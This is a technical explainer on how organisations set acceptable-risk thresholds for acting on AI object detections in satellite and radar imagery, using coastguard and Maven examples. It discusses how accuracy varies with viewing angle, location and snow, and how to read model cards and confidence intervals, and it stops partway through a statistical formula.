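# Setting acceptable-risk thresholds for acting on AI object identification in imagery

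## What an automated detection tells an operator

Automated object identification uses software to find and name objects, such as ships, vehicles or aircraft on an airfield, in images from satellites, aircraft and drones. Some of these are photographs, and others are images that a computer builds from radar echoes. Developers train the software, usually a neural network, on thousands of examples that people have marked by hand. Coastguards, fisheries inspectors, disaster-relief agencies and armed forces use the results, largely because satellites now send down more imagery than people can look through.

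The software makes mistakes, and it makes more of them in some conditions than in others. An organisation that relies on it therefore needs an acceptable-risk threshold, which is a rule for how sure the organisation must be of a result before acting on it. Where to set the threshold depends on how accurate the software is in the conditions at hand and how much harm its mistakes can do. Someone must also have the authority to accept the risk that remains.

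### From image to decision

Skylight, a free ship-monitoring service that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) runs for maritime agencies, is a well-documented civilian case. In the process that *Satellite Imagery and AI* (Beukema, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) describes, a satellite records an image of the sea and sends it to a ground station. Skylight copies the image to its own servers, a model searches it for vessels, and the results appear on the user's screen. For the European radar satellite Sentinel-1, this takes about five hours, most of it spent getting the image down from orbit. A ship travelling at 10 knots covers 50 nautical miles in that time, so a vessel may be far from the position shown on the screen.

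Each detection the model outputs consists of a location in the image (usually a box around the object), a label such as "vessel", and a score from 0 to 1. Detections with higher scores are generally more reliable, but a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right until someone has calibrated the scores against known results.

Skylight also shows the user a small crop of the image, centred on the detection, so that they can inspect the object. It then compares the detection with the Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio signal by which most vessels broadcast their position. Detections with no matching signal interest analysts most because they may be "dark" vessels, which are not broadcasting, though they may also be rocks.

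The person at the screen can respond in four ways:

- Act on the detection. Argentina's authorities intercepted a Vanuatu-flagged vessel, the XINRUN 579, in the country's exclusive economic zone after real-time alerts, according to Skylight's *Real-Time Intelligence Powers Argentina’s Fight Against Illegal Fishing*. The case ended in a fine.
- Have an analyst check it. A trained person studies the crop, the surrounding sea and any other records, and confirms or dismisses the detection.
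- Request another image, or data from another kind of sensor. The general term is further collection. In a Marshall Islands campaign against dark vessels, the fisheries authority went from coarse images of a wide area to sharp images of a small one, and then sent an air patrol. That account comes from Vantor, a satellite-imagery company with a commercial interest in the method.
- Leave it. Skylight's Sentinel-1 model alone produced 54,713 detections in one week of April 2025, and no group of agencies could send a boat to each of them.

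Checking a detection and collecting more imagery both provide information but take time. An analyst may need minutes, whereas Sentinel-1 returns to the same waters only about every two weeks, so an agency that wants a second look the same day has to order it from another satellite or send an aircraft.

### Detecting, classing and identifying

Detecting an object means establishing that something is there. Classifying it means saying what kind of thing it is, such as a ship rather than an oil platform. Identifying it means naming the type of ship or the individual ship. Software that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another, so an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which task it describes.

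The xView3 competition of 2021 shows how much a model's scores can differ between tasks. The US Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch, an organisation that tracks fishing activity by satellite, asked competitors to find dark vessels in Sentinel-1 radar images, and scored each task separately. The boxes round the objects took up only 0.005% of the pixels. *xView3-SAR* (Paolo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall with both false alarms and misses. The winning model scored 0.77 at detecting man-made objects at sea, but only 0.53 within two kilometres of the shore, where rocks and radar reflections from the land cause confusion. It scored 0.94 at telling vessels from fixed structures and 0.84 at telling fishing vessels from others.

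The organisers calculated the 0.94, which looks like the best of these results, only over detections for which they had information about the vessel. An operator can therefore infer little from it about vessels the model never found. The figure for fishing vessels needs a different caution because, as Paolo and colleagues note, a person often cannot tell a fishing vessel from another vessel by looking at such an image. They took many of their labels from AIS records of how ships moved. An analyst who receives a detection labelled "fishing vessel" may thus be able to confirm that it is a vessel but not that it is a fishing vessel. A sharper image might settle the question, but AIS would not if the vessel is not broadcasting its position.

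Military users set a stricter standard for identification. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), explained the term "positive identification" in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*. The NGA analyses imagery for the armed forces and the intelligence services. Whitworth said it tells the decision-maker how confident it is that it has distinguished a target, above all from a noncombatant. A model's label can contribute to that judgement, but it does not show who is driving a truck or whether a vessel's crew has a fishing licence.

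### Counting right and wrong answers

To measure a model's accuracy, testers run it on images in which people have already marked every object, then compare the two sets of marks. They need a rule for how closely the model's box must match the true outline to count as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the box and the outline share divided by the total area they cover together. It equals 1 when they coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. *SpaceNet MVOI* (Weir, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2019), a study of how well models find buildings in satellite images of Atlanta, counted a detection as correct if this ratio exceeded 0.5.

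Requiring an overlap of more than 0.5 is stricter than it sounds. If a box is exactly the right size but is shifted by a third of its length, it shares two-thirds of a box with the true outline, and together they cover four-thirds. The overlap is exactly 0.5, so the detection fails. The test then records two errors, a false alarm for the misplaced box and a miss for the building. A mapmaker may well want that strictness, but a patrol crew heading for a ship would hardly notice an error of 20 metres. Skylight's annotators marked each vessel in the radar and Sentinel-2 images with a single point.

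Once the rule is fixed, its results can be counted. Suppose a stretch of sea contains 1,000 candidate objects. Of these, 100 are vessels and the rest are whitecaps, small icebergs and rocks, which Beukema and colleagues list as typical sources of false alarms. The counts below are invented.

| | Vessel | Not a vessel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports a vessel | 90 | 30 (false alarms) | 120 |
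| Model reports nothing | 10 (misses) | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is a detection with the wrong label or with no object behind it. A miss is an object that the model fails to report, or that a person wrongly dismisses after the model reports it. Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, here 90 out of 120, or 75%. Recall is the share of the objects present that the model reports, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The base rate is the share of candidates that are the kind of object sought, here 10%.

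Precision depends heavily on the base rate. In emptier waters, where only 20 of 1,000 candidates are vessels, the same model with the same error rates for vessels and other objects would find 18 vessels and raise about 33 false alarms. Its precision would drop to about 35%, while its recall would stay at 90%. A precision figure from a busy shipping lane is therefore a poor guide to the model's precision in a remote reserve.

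The F1 score combines the two measures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the counts in the table, the F1 score is 0.82. A model with 90% precision and 75% recall would have the same F1 score, but a coastguard using it would make fewer wasted trips and overlook more vessels. Skylight's developers report an F1 score of 0.827 for their Sentinel-1 model, and separately explain that their models favour precision because users cannot spare fuel to chase vessels that do not exist and will accept some loss of recall. For example, the model that detects ships' lights at night discards every detection under cloud, because moonlit cloud can resemble a vessel. A rescue service searching for a liferaft would probably favour recall.

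### Angle, aspect and resolution

An operating condition is anything about the image, scene, object or sensor that changes accuracy, such as snow on a roof or a camouflage net. Several of the best-studied conditions concern viewing geometry.

The nadir is the point on the ground directly beneath the sensor, and the off-nadir angle measures how far from that point the sensor is aimed. At 0 degrees the view is vertical. At 50 degrees the view is oblique, so tall buildings hide what is behind them and their roofs appear displaced from their bases. A near-vertical view may be unavailable when an image is urgent, because a satellite may have to capture a place from the side if it will not pass over it soon. Weir and colleagues note that after Hurricane Maria in 2017, the first public high-resolution, cloud-free image of San Juan, Puerto Rico, had an off-nadir angle of 51.9 degrees.

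Radar specialists often give the depression angle instead. They measure it at the sensor, from the horizontal down to the line of sight, so a small depression angle means a shallow view. The depression angle and the off-nadir angle add up to 90 degrees. A radar image taken at a depression angle of 30 degrees therefore has an off-nadir angle of 60 degrees, which makes it much more oblique than a photograph taken at an off-nadir angle of 30 degrees. Anyone comparing two accuracy tables should check which angle each one uses.

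Aspect is the side of the object that faces the sensor. A ship seen from the bow has a different outline and pattern of radar echoes from the same ship seen broadside. Whoever orders an image can request a particular off-nadir angle but cannot control the ship's heading.

Ground resolution is how fine a detail an image can show. For photographs, people often quote the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one pixel covers. Weir and colleagues used images from a single satellite pass, and this distance rose from 0.46 metres at 7.8 degrees off-nadir to 1.67 metres at 54 degrees. A boat 30 metres long would shrink from about 65 pixels to about 18. Pixel size and resolution can also differ. The radar images Paolo and colleagues used have a pixel every 10 metres but a resolution of only about 20 metres, so the same boat would be about three pixels long and show almost no detail.

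Accuracy varies with viewing angle, so testers often report it separately for each condition band, which is a range of angles or of some other condition. Weir and colleagues used three bands: up to 25 degrees off-nadir, between 25 and 40, and 40 or more. Every model they tested did worst in the most oblique band.

### Roles, and the scale of present use

The developer builds and tests the model and records the results. An accrediting body, which should be independent of the user, reviews this work; NGA has set up a pilot accreditation scheme for imagery models. The operator receives the detections and uses them day to day. The decision authority is entitled to accept the risk of acting on a detection that may be wrong. A collection manager decides where and when to use each sensor, and so controls whether a request for another image succeeds. In a small coastguard, one duty officer may be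 both operator and decision authority, and collection management may amount to placing an order with a commercial supplier.

Each of these roles has only part of the knowledge needed to set a threshold. The developer knows how often the model errs, but only the decision authority knows how serious a wasted patrol is, and the authority has usually never seen the test data. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Whitworth described Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for object detection, as an aid to decisions and "not a decision-maker", and said that accountability rests with a commander.

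The Pentagon began Maven in 2017 and handed its imagery work to NGA in January 2023, according to NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* (GEOINT means geospatial intelligence). NGA Maven detects, identifies and characterises objects in imagery and video. In March 2026, NGA's deputy director, Brett Markham, told a subcommittee of the US House Armed Services Committee that the programme "produces millions of detections", has more than 30,000 active users and incorporates more than 40 tools from the armed services and combatant commands (Markham, 2026). The commands report that it has cut the time to detect objects of interest by as much as 80% in some cases. Markham gave no figure for how many detections are correct. According to NGA's page, Maven has helped raise its models' accuracy to human level or above, but the page gives no numbers either.

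NGA Maven is easy to confuse with the Maven Smart System. Breaking Defense (2025) describes NGA Maven as an imagery analysis tool and treats the Smart System as a separate product. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) describes the Smart System as a government-owned platform, developed by Palantir, that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Because that figure covers a wider platform, it does not mean that NGA Maven's 30,000 users have tripled. A Pentagon memo reported by DefenseScoop (2026) also separates how the two are run, moving the Smart System's administration and oversight from NGA to the department's Chief Digital and AI Office.

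Terrill reports that defense officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, which is more than 20 an hour. The officials' statement does not show how many of those targets began as automated detections in imagery, or how long anyone spent checking each one. But at that pace, a rule agreed in advance matters more than it would for an analyst who had a day to decide.

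### The patrol-boat example

A coastguard watches over a marine reserve that no vessel may enter. In a new satellite image, the model has marked one detection, labelled "vessel" with a score of 0.9, and there is no AIS signal nearby. The duty officer must decide whether to send the patrol boat. All the numbers in this example are invented.

In past tests, detections with a score of 0.9 were correct 93% of the time when the off-nadir angle was 25 degrees or less, but only 70% of the time when it was above 40 degrees. An officer who looks only at the score would treat the two situations alike.

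The coastguard has also put its losses on a common scale. A needless patrol counts as 60 units, which covers fuel, crew time and the boat's absence from other work. Failing to send the boat to a real vessel counts as 40, and getting another image counts as 5. Sending the boat to a real vessel, or leaving a rock alone, counts as zero, because the scale measures only losses from wrong choices and from paying for more information. A wasted trip is therefore 1.5 times as bad as a missed vessel, which is consistent with the preference of Skylight's users. A coastguard with more boats, or a more fragile reserve, might well consider a missed vessel worse.

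## How accuracy changes with viewing angle and other conditions

The coastguard's figures, 93% correct in near-vertical images and 70% in oblique ones, are invented, but published tests show drops of that size and larger. Geometry explains some of this loss.

### What an oblique view does to an image

A pixel covers a patch of ground much as a torch beam does. A torch pointed straight down lights a small circle. If the holder tilts it, the beam travels farther before it reaches the ground, so the patch of light widens. The beam also meets the ground at a slant, so the patch lengthens. For a sensor over flat ground with an off-nadir angle of θ:

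pixel width (across the line of sight) = vertical width × 1/cos θ

pixel length (along the line of sight) = vertical length × 1/cos² θ

At 25 degrees from vertical, the pixel is only 1.1 times as wide and 1.2 times as long as in a vertical view. At 45 degrees it is 1.4 times as wide and twice as long, so it covers 2.8 times as much ground.

These flat-ground formulas understate the loss for satellites at very oblique angles because they ignore the Earth's curvature. In Weir and colleagues' Atlanta images, pixels grew by a factor of 3.6 between 7.8 and 54 degrees, whereas the formula for length gives 2.8. The images came from WorldView-2, which orbits about 770 kilometres up. From that height, a line of sight 54 degrees from the vertical at the satellite is about 65 degrees from the vertical where it meets the ground. The formulas are good enough for drones.

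Buildings also appear to lean away from the sensor in an oblique photograph. The roof shifts by the building's height times tan θ, which is also the length of the strip of ground hidden behind the building. Some models estimate this shift and correct for it, but one of the newest, *LoDEOT* (2026), was still off by an average of 5.23 pixels on BONAI, a standard set of oblique building images.

Building lean can lower a model's accuracy score even when the model outlines the roof perfectly. If a house is 6 metres tall and 12 metres deep, its roof appears displaced by 4 metres at 34 degrees off-nadir. That is a third of the house's depth, which is enough for the outline to fail the overlap test. According to *ObliCity* (2026), a benchmark for measuring roof displacement, even a perfect correction for lean can leave the overlap unchanged, because models draw roofs smaller than they are.

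Some of the accuracy that models lose at oblique angles is mapping accuracy, which a patrol crew does not need. At a 45-degree viewing angle, the top of a 5-metre-tall wheelhouse appears shifted by 5 metres, but the boat is still where the image shows it.

A satellite operator can avoid the problem by always pointing the camera straight down. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) proposes a small aircraft-spotting satellite that does this for that reason, although it could photograph only what it passed over.

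### Twenty-seven views of Atlanta

Most sets of satellite images show each place from only one angle, so researchers cannot use them to separate the effect of angle from that of place, season or weather. They can with SpaceNet MVOI, which Weir and colleagues released in 2019, because the WorldView-2 satellite photographed the same 665 square kilometres in and around Atlanta 27 times within five minutes on 22 December 2009. The viewing angles ranged from −32.5 to 54 degrees, with negative values for images taken looking south. Expert annotators outlined 126,747 buildings on the most vertical image, and the same outlines were used for all 27. The testers set aside every view of a fifth of the locations, so no model was trained on another view of a test building.

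The table gives F1 scores for TernausNet, the strongest of the models. Each column is for a version trained on a different set of viewing angles.

| Test images | Learned from all angles | Learned up to 25° | Learned 25° to 40° | Learned 40° and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25° | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 25° to 40° | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 40° and over | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

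Very oblique images are harder even for a model trained only on them. That model scored 0.27 on very oblique images, while a model trained on near-vertical images scored 0.59 on near-vertical ones. Accuracy drops further when the training images don't include the viewing angle, and the near-vertical model scored only 0.04 on very oblique images. Adding oblique images to the training set partly offsets this drop. A model trained on all angles scored 0.22 in the most oblique band, slightly below the model trained only on very oblique images.

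The models' scores fell at different rates as the viewing angle became more oblique. Between the near-vertical and very oblique bands, YOLT, a detector designed for overhead imagery, lost 59% of its score, while Mask R-CNN, a general-purpose detector, lost 82%. A coastguard that changes its model therefore needs a new table of accuracy by angle.

Weir and colleagues also calculated how well each model did at angles missing from its training, as a fraction of its score after training on those angles. Mask R-CNN scored 0.78 and TernausNet 0.42, although TernausNet was more accurate overall. This fraction favors weak models because it divides by a score that is already low. An operator deciding whether to act on a detection needs the model's actual accuracy at the angle from which the image was taken.

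For buildings, lean, hidden sides and lighting contribute more to the decline than coarse pixels do. Weir and colleagues degraded every image to 1.67 metres per pixel, the coarsest resolution in the set, and retrained TernausNet. Its scores in the three bands were 0.59, 0.41 and 0.22, almost the same as before. The result may not carry over to smaller objects. Weir and colleagues note that earlier work on small cars found that models did better with artificially sharpened images, and a fishing boat is closer in size to a car than to a warehouse.

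Models also did worse on views facing south than on views facing north from similar angles, especially if they had been trained only on north-facing views. Weir and colleagues attribute this to lighting. In late December the sun over Atlanta climbs no more than about 33 degrees above the southern horizon, so a wall 10 metres high casts a shadow at least 15 metres long. A satellite looking south sees the shaded sides of buildings, while one looking north sees the sunlit sides. Every view of 40 degrees or more happened to face north, the better-lit direction, so very oblique views facing south might score even lower than those did.

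Researchers choose where to set the boundaries between viewing-angle bands. *S2Looking* (2021), a set of side-looking satellite images for spotting new buildings, treats anything above about 15 degrees as off-nadir, while Weir and colleagues count everything up to 25 degrees as near-vertical. Two models described as "tested on off-nadir imagery" can therefore have been tested at quite different angles.

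### Later results, and other objects

The 2019 scores are out of date because models have improved since. Topcoder's *The Challenge Defined* reports that the best entry in a public contest on the same images found 90% of buildings larger than 105 square metres but only 20% of those under 40 square metres. Partial tree cover reduced accuracy only slightly, but south-facing views remained a problem.

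The contest also showed that the models made similar errors, even though they used different network designs. For more than 80% of the buildings, either all of the top five entries found the building or none did, and their false alarms were similar too. Agreement between two models on the same image therefore gives an operator less reassurance than agreement between two independent opinions would.

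In *Improving Building Segmentation for Off-Nadir Satellite Imagery*, Hao, Baireddy and colleagues (2021) reported much higher F1 scores on the Atlanta images than those from two years earlier. Their scores were about 0.78 in the near-vertical band, 0.74 in the middle one and 0.64 in the most oblique. However, they scored the model on which pixels belonged to buildings, which is more forgiving than scoring each building's outline. They also redrew the outlines by hand on test images above 40 degrees, so building lean no longer counted against the model there. Because of these differences, we can't tell from the two sets of scores how much of the gain came from a better model. Within their own tests, giving the model the viewing angle and pixel size raised the most oblique score only from 0.635 to 0.642.

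Tests on ships and aircraft rarely isolate angle in this way. The developers of *RarePlanes* (2020), a dataset for aircraft detection, generated artificial images of airports with varied look angle, weather, time of day and strength of sunlight, which shows what they expected to matter. For ships, heading also causes a scoring problem. *Automatic Ship Detection of Remote Sensing Images from Google Earth* (2018) uses the example of a ship seven times as long as it is wide. If the model's box has the right size and position but is 15 degrees off the ship's heading, the overlap is only 0.38 and the detection counts as wrong.

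The Atlanta figures therefore cannot replace the coastguard's own tests. They suggest that the coastguard's accuracy will fall as the view becomes more oblique, but boats are low, sit on a plain background and have nothing nearby to hide them. Waves, which do not appear in the Atlanta images, might matter more.

### The radar tradition

Military researchers worked on this problem in radar imagery long before neural networks became the dominant method. In an oblique radar image, the top of a tall object appears shifted towards the sensor because its echo returns before the base's, whereas in a photograph the top leans away. Objects also cast radar shadows, which are patches that the beam cannot reach. A vehicle 3 metres tall casts a shadow about 11 metres long at a depression angle of 15 degrees but only 3 metres long at 45 degrees, and the vehicle looks quite different.

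In the 1990s a US military programme called MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Recognition) divided its tests into standard and extended operating conditions. Under standard conditions the test images closely resemble the training images. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, described the extended ones, which the programme chose to reflect real battlefields:

- changes in depression angle, and in squint angle, which is how far forward or back the radar looks from directly sideways
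- articulation, meaning movable parts in a new position, such as a turned turret
- changes in configuration, such as added equipment
- obscuration, when something else hides part of the vehicle
- differences between individual vehicles of the same type

Keydel and colleagues warned that software which recognises vehicles by matching them to stored examples can handle only the situations those examples cover. MSTAR's designers hoped to avoid this limitation by predicting how a vehicle would look in new conditions. Modern networks have the same limitation because they learn from examples.

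The programme's public images, which show ten types of military vehicle, are still the usual benchmark. In the standard test, the software learns from images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on new ones taken at 15 degrees. Networks now get about 99% right, but the change in angle is so small that this is weak evidence of how accurate they would be in other conditions. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes extended tests in which the software again learns at 17 degrees, but the test images are taken at angles of up to 30 or 45 degrees, or show different versions of the same tank.

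Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured how depression angle affects accuracy on ATRNet-STAR, a newer and larger dataset of radar images showing 40 types of civilian vehicle at 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees. He trained networks on every possible selection of these angles, using the same number of images for each network, and tested them at the angles he had left out. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees away and 26% at 45 degrees away, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

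These averages cover a wide range. A network trained at 30 degrees got 71% right at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees got only 42% right at 60 degrees, although the difference in angle was 15 degrees both times. A rule that subtracts a fixed number of points per degree could therefore be wrong by almost 30 points. Adding training angles did not help when the total number of images stayed fixed. Shaya did not test whether much more data at every angle would help.

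In radar images, most of the loss in accuracy came from testing networks at angles they had not trained on. Networks trained on a single depression angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-out images from that same angle, so no angle was very hard once a network had trained on it. These scores are probably slightly too high, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates. In the Atlanta photographs, very oblique images stayed hard even for a model that had trained on them. There is therefore good reason to collect more training images at oblique angles to improve accuracy on vehicles in radar, but doing the same for buildings in photographs would only partly solve the problem.

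Published accuracy figures for articulation and concealment are harder to find. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey, lists both among the conditions that change a vehicle's radar echoes, along with the vehicle's material and the sensor's resolution. It reports that models often do worse when these conditions differ from those in the training data, partly because the models rely on patterns that hold only within one dataset. This supports caution about identifying a vehicle under a camouflage net, but an operator cannot derive an accuracy figure from it.

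### Snow, season and unfamiliar places

The best-known accuracy figures for a military system come from a February 2024 Bloomberg article about Maven. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of the article, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. A second summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, gives the same 60% and 84% figures and attributes the human figure to analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It omits the snow figure but adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate fell elsewhere.

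Neither summary gives the number of images, their resolution or the date of the test. "Identified a tank 60% of the time" seems to describe recall, not how often Maven mistook something else for a tank. There is also no figure for soldiers in snow, and they may have done worse too, so the drop from 60% to 30% does not show that the gap between people and software widened. The figures are reasonable evidence that snow once badly reduced Maven's performance, but they are poor evidence of how well it works now, because they are at least two and a half years old and NGA has since claimed human-level accuracy, though without quantifying it.

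OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reproduces an article's opening account of a 2020 exercise. Software scanned satellite images at an army base in North Carolina and picked out a decommissioned tank. Soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system then sent a message to a rocket launcher. If the software is right 60% of the time and people are right 84% of the time, accuracy depends heavily on a confirmation step like this one.

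According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book about Maven, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against yellow dust. The software also struggled with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, a kind of configuration change that MSTAR's designers had considered. The book is weak confirmation of the snow figure because it may draw on the same sources as the Bloomberg article.

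In civilian tests, accuracy also fell in unfamiliar places. Weir and colleagues tested a model trained on Atlanta in Las Vegas, and one trained on Las Vegas in Atlanta. Each had scored above 0.6 in its own city. After the researchers matched the colours of the two sets of images, the Atlanta model scored 0.01 in Las Vegas, even though it had been trained on images from 27 viewing angles. The Las Vegas model scored 0.00 on a near-vertical image of Atlanta.

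Some places are also harder even when the training data includes them. In an earlier SpaceNet contest, entrants had training images from all four cities, but the winner's F1 score was 0.885 in Las Vegas and 0.544 in Khartoum, according to *Deep Learning Approach for Building Detection in Satellite Multispectral Imagery* (2018). The organisers' account, *SpaceNet* (2018), explains part of the difference by noting that many houses in Las Vegas stand well apart and are of similar size, whereas Khartoum's buildings vary more and contrast less with the ground.

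A model may fail in new places partly because it has learned to recognise the place as well as the object. Shaya blanked out the vehicles in the ATRNet-STAR images and trained a network on the backgrounds alone. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 63% of the time, because particular vehicles tended to appear against particular ground. A network trained on whole images scored 97% on the scenes it had learned from but 23% in new ones. When Shaya removed the backgrounds and left only the vehicles, accuracy in the new scenes rose to 31%. On the much older MSTAR images, a network reached 73% with the vehicles blanked out. High test accuracy can therefore come partly from the ground around the object, and that part is lost when the software is used in a new place.

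Researchers have studied the effect of season less. WorldView-2 took all 27 Atlanta images within five minutes on one December day, so they don't show summer foliage and cover only one position of the sun. Snow is also seasonal, but the Maven report does not separate the effects of white ground, falling snow, low sun and the whitening of the tank itself. A coastguard at high latitudes would want separate results for winter, when the sun is low and sea ice might add false alarms.

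### Conditions in combination

The evidence is strongest for viewing angle, because the Atlanta and ATRNet-STAR tests varied it while holding most other conditions constant. Accuracy reliably falls far from the angles a model was trained on, as it did for every model tested, but the size of the drop depends on the model, its training images and the object. The effect of an unfamiliar place is also well supported and can be larger than that of angle, but nobody can predict it for a new place without testing there. The figure for snow comes second-hand from one press report.

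All these figures describe one change at a time, but real images often combine several. In 1998 John Mossing and Timothy Ross used the MSTAR data to test changes from the training conditions, first one at a time and then together. Their design allowed for a combined effect different from what the separate effects suggest.

Suppose the coastguard knows that detections scoring 0.9 are correct 93% of the time in near-vertical images of a calm sea, 70% in oblique images of a calm sea and 80% in near-vertical images of a rough sea. It has never tested oblique images of a rough sea. If the effects of angle and sea state were independent, it could multiply them to estimate an accuracy of about 60% for that combination (93% × 70/93 × 80/93). The true figure would be lower if breaking waves resemble boats mainly from the side, or higher if the same few rocks cause most of the false alarms in both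 the oblique and rough-sea tests.

In the Atlanta results, the effect of a very oblique view depended on the type of area. In near-vertical images, TernausNet scored almost the same in dense residential areas (0.66) as in urban ones (0.64). In very oblique images, its score fell by 0.41 in the residential areas and by 0.30 in the urban ones. The effect of viewing angle also depends on lighting, because low winter sun lights the walls that face one satellite and leaves those that face another in shade.

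Shaya found that adding training images of most vehicle types at a new angle can make networks worse at identifying the remaining types at that angle. He trained networks on 40 vehicle types at a depression angle of 15 degrees, and on 30 of those types at 60 degrees as well. At 60 degrees, the networks correctly identified the other ten types only 9% of the time, compared with 22% when no type had training images at that angle. The networks had apparently learned that any vehicle seen at 60 degrees must be one of the 30 types they had been trained on at that angle, and they labeled nine in ten images of the other ten types as one of those 30.

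An overall average would hide the low accuracy on the missing types. The 30 well-covered types scored 69% at 60 degrees, so if all 40 types were equally common, overall accuracy at that angle would be about 54%, six times the figure for the missing types. Shaya proposes comparing the image's angle with that of the nearest training image for each type of vehicle the software might name, and sending the detection to an analyst when the gap is large. The image's angle is always known, so the check doesn't need better software, but it does need a record of what the training set contained.

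Testing every combination of conditions is rarely practical. Kahler, Blasch and Goodwon (2007), in *Operating condition modeling for ATR fusion assessment*, sort operating conditions into those of the sensor, the environment, the target and the algorithm's training, each with its own subdivisions. Just five conditions with three levels each make 243 combinations, and some, such as an oblique view of a rare vessel in snow, may hardly ever occur in test data. Developers can instead build a second model that predicts accuracy from the conditions, though its predictions also need checking where data are sparse. The 60% that the coastguard calculated for oblique images of a rough sea is a guess, and the coastguard should not put it in its accuracy table beside the three figures it measured.

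## Reading a model's documentation and accreditation

The coastguard would normally get its accuracy table from the developer, in a short document called a model card. The card covers what the model is for, how the developer tested it and how accurate it was in each condition band. Some models also have an accreditation from an outside reviewer. For a given detection, the duty officer needs the line of the card that fits that image, if there is one.

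### The model-card proposal

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were mainly concerned with models that make judgements about people. An average can hide poor accuracy for a minority, so they asked developers to report results separately for each cultural, demographic or physical group. There was a precedent in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration has required drug companies to break down trial results by age, race and gender since 1998.

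They also wanted results for combinations of groups, and gave the example of Emma DeGraffenreid, one of several Black women who sued General Motors for discrimination and lost. The company could show that it hired women and that it hired Black people, but the women were white and the Black employees were men. Similarly, an imagery model may look acceptable when its results are broken down by angle or by sea state, yet fail on oblique images of a rough sea.

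A full model card has nine sections. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that the section on factors covers instruments and surroundings as well as groups of people, so viewing angle and snow belong there. Other sections describe the test images and how the developer calculated each measure, and the section on quantitative analyses gives the results for each factor and each combination of factors. The opening section records the model's version, which an operator should check first because a card for last year's version may not describe the software now running.

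### What each condition band should state

For each condition band, a user of imagery models needs to know:

- How many objects and how many detections the test included, because recall depends on the first count and precision on the second.
- Precision and recall, given separately and not only combined in an F1 score.
- The score cut-off. Suppose the developer counted only detections scoring 0.8 or more, but the coastguard's screen shows everything above 0.3. The screen will then show more real vessels than the card suggests, along with many more false alarms.
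- The overlap rule, or for ships the distance within which a detection counts as a match.
- The base rate in the test set, without which nobody can adjust the precision for busier or emptier waters.
- Where and when the sensor took the images, since accuracy can collapse in an unfamiliar place.
- Whether any test images resembled the training images. If a developer splits a collection at random, pictures of the same harbour on the same morning can land in both sets, and the model then gets credit for recognising the harbour.

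The card for the coastguard's model might contain these lines for detections scoring about 0.9. The counts are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Off-nadir angle and sea | Detections tested | Correct | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25°, calm | 300 | 279 | 93% | 90% to 95% |
| 25° to 40°, calm | 40 | 36 | 90% | 77% to 96% |
| Over 40°, calm | 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |
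| Up to 25°, rough | 100 | 80 | 80% | 71% to 87% |
| Over 40°, rough | 0 | – | not tested | – |

### How much 36 out of 40 proves

In the band from 25 to 40 degrees, the model was right 36 times out of 40, or 90%. Another 40 detections from the same conditions might have given 33 or 38. The last column of the table shows how far chance could have moved each result. It uses the Wilson interval, a standard method that works reasonably well for small samples. If p is the share correct, n is the number of detections and z is 1.96 (the value for a 95% interval), the two ends are:

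[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 40, z²/2n is 0.048 and z²/n is 0.096. The square root is 0.0534, which multiplied by 1.96 gives 0.105. The interval therefore runs from (0.948 − 0.105) ÷ 1.096 to (0.948 + 0.105) ÷ 1.096, or about 77% to 96%.

A model with a true accuracy of only 77% would still get 36 or more out of 40 right in about 3% of such tests, so the coastguard can't rule out an accuracy that low. With 360 correct out of 400, also 90%, the interval would run only from 87% to 93%.

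The textbook formula for a margin of error gives 81% to 99% for the same result, but that lower limit is too high. The formula fails completely when a model makes no mistakes. For 40 correct out of 40, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the test had proved the model perfect, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 91% to 100%.

The intervals also matter when the officer compares two lines of the card. The model scored 93% in near-vertical images and 90% in the middle band, but the middle band's true figure could be anywhere from slightly better than the near-vertical one to 16 points worse. The developer has not tested the middle band enough to tell whether the model works nearly as well at 35 degrees as at 10.

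Even 77% to 96% may be too narrow, because the formula treats the 40 detections as separate trials. Suppose they came from only four images, with ten in each. The detections in one image share the same light, haze and waves, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the sample size:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

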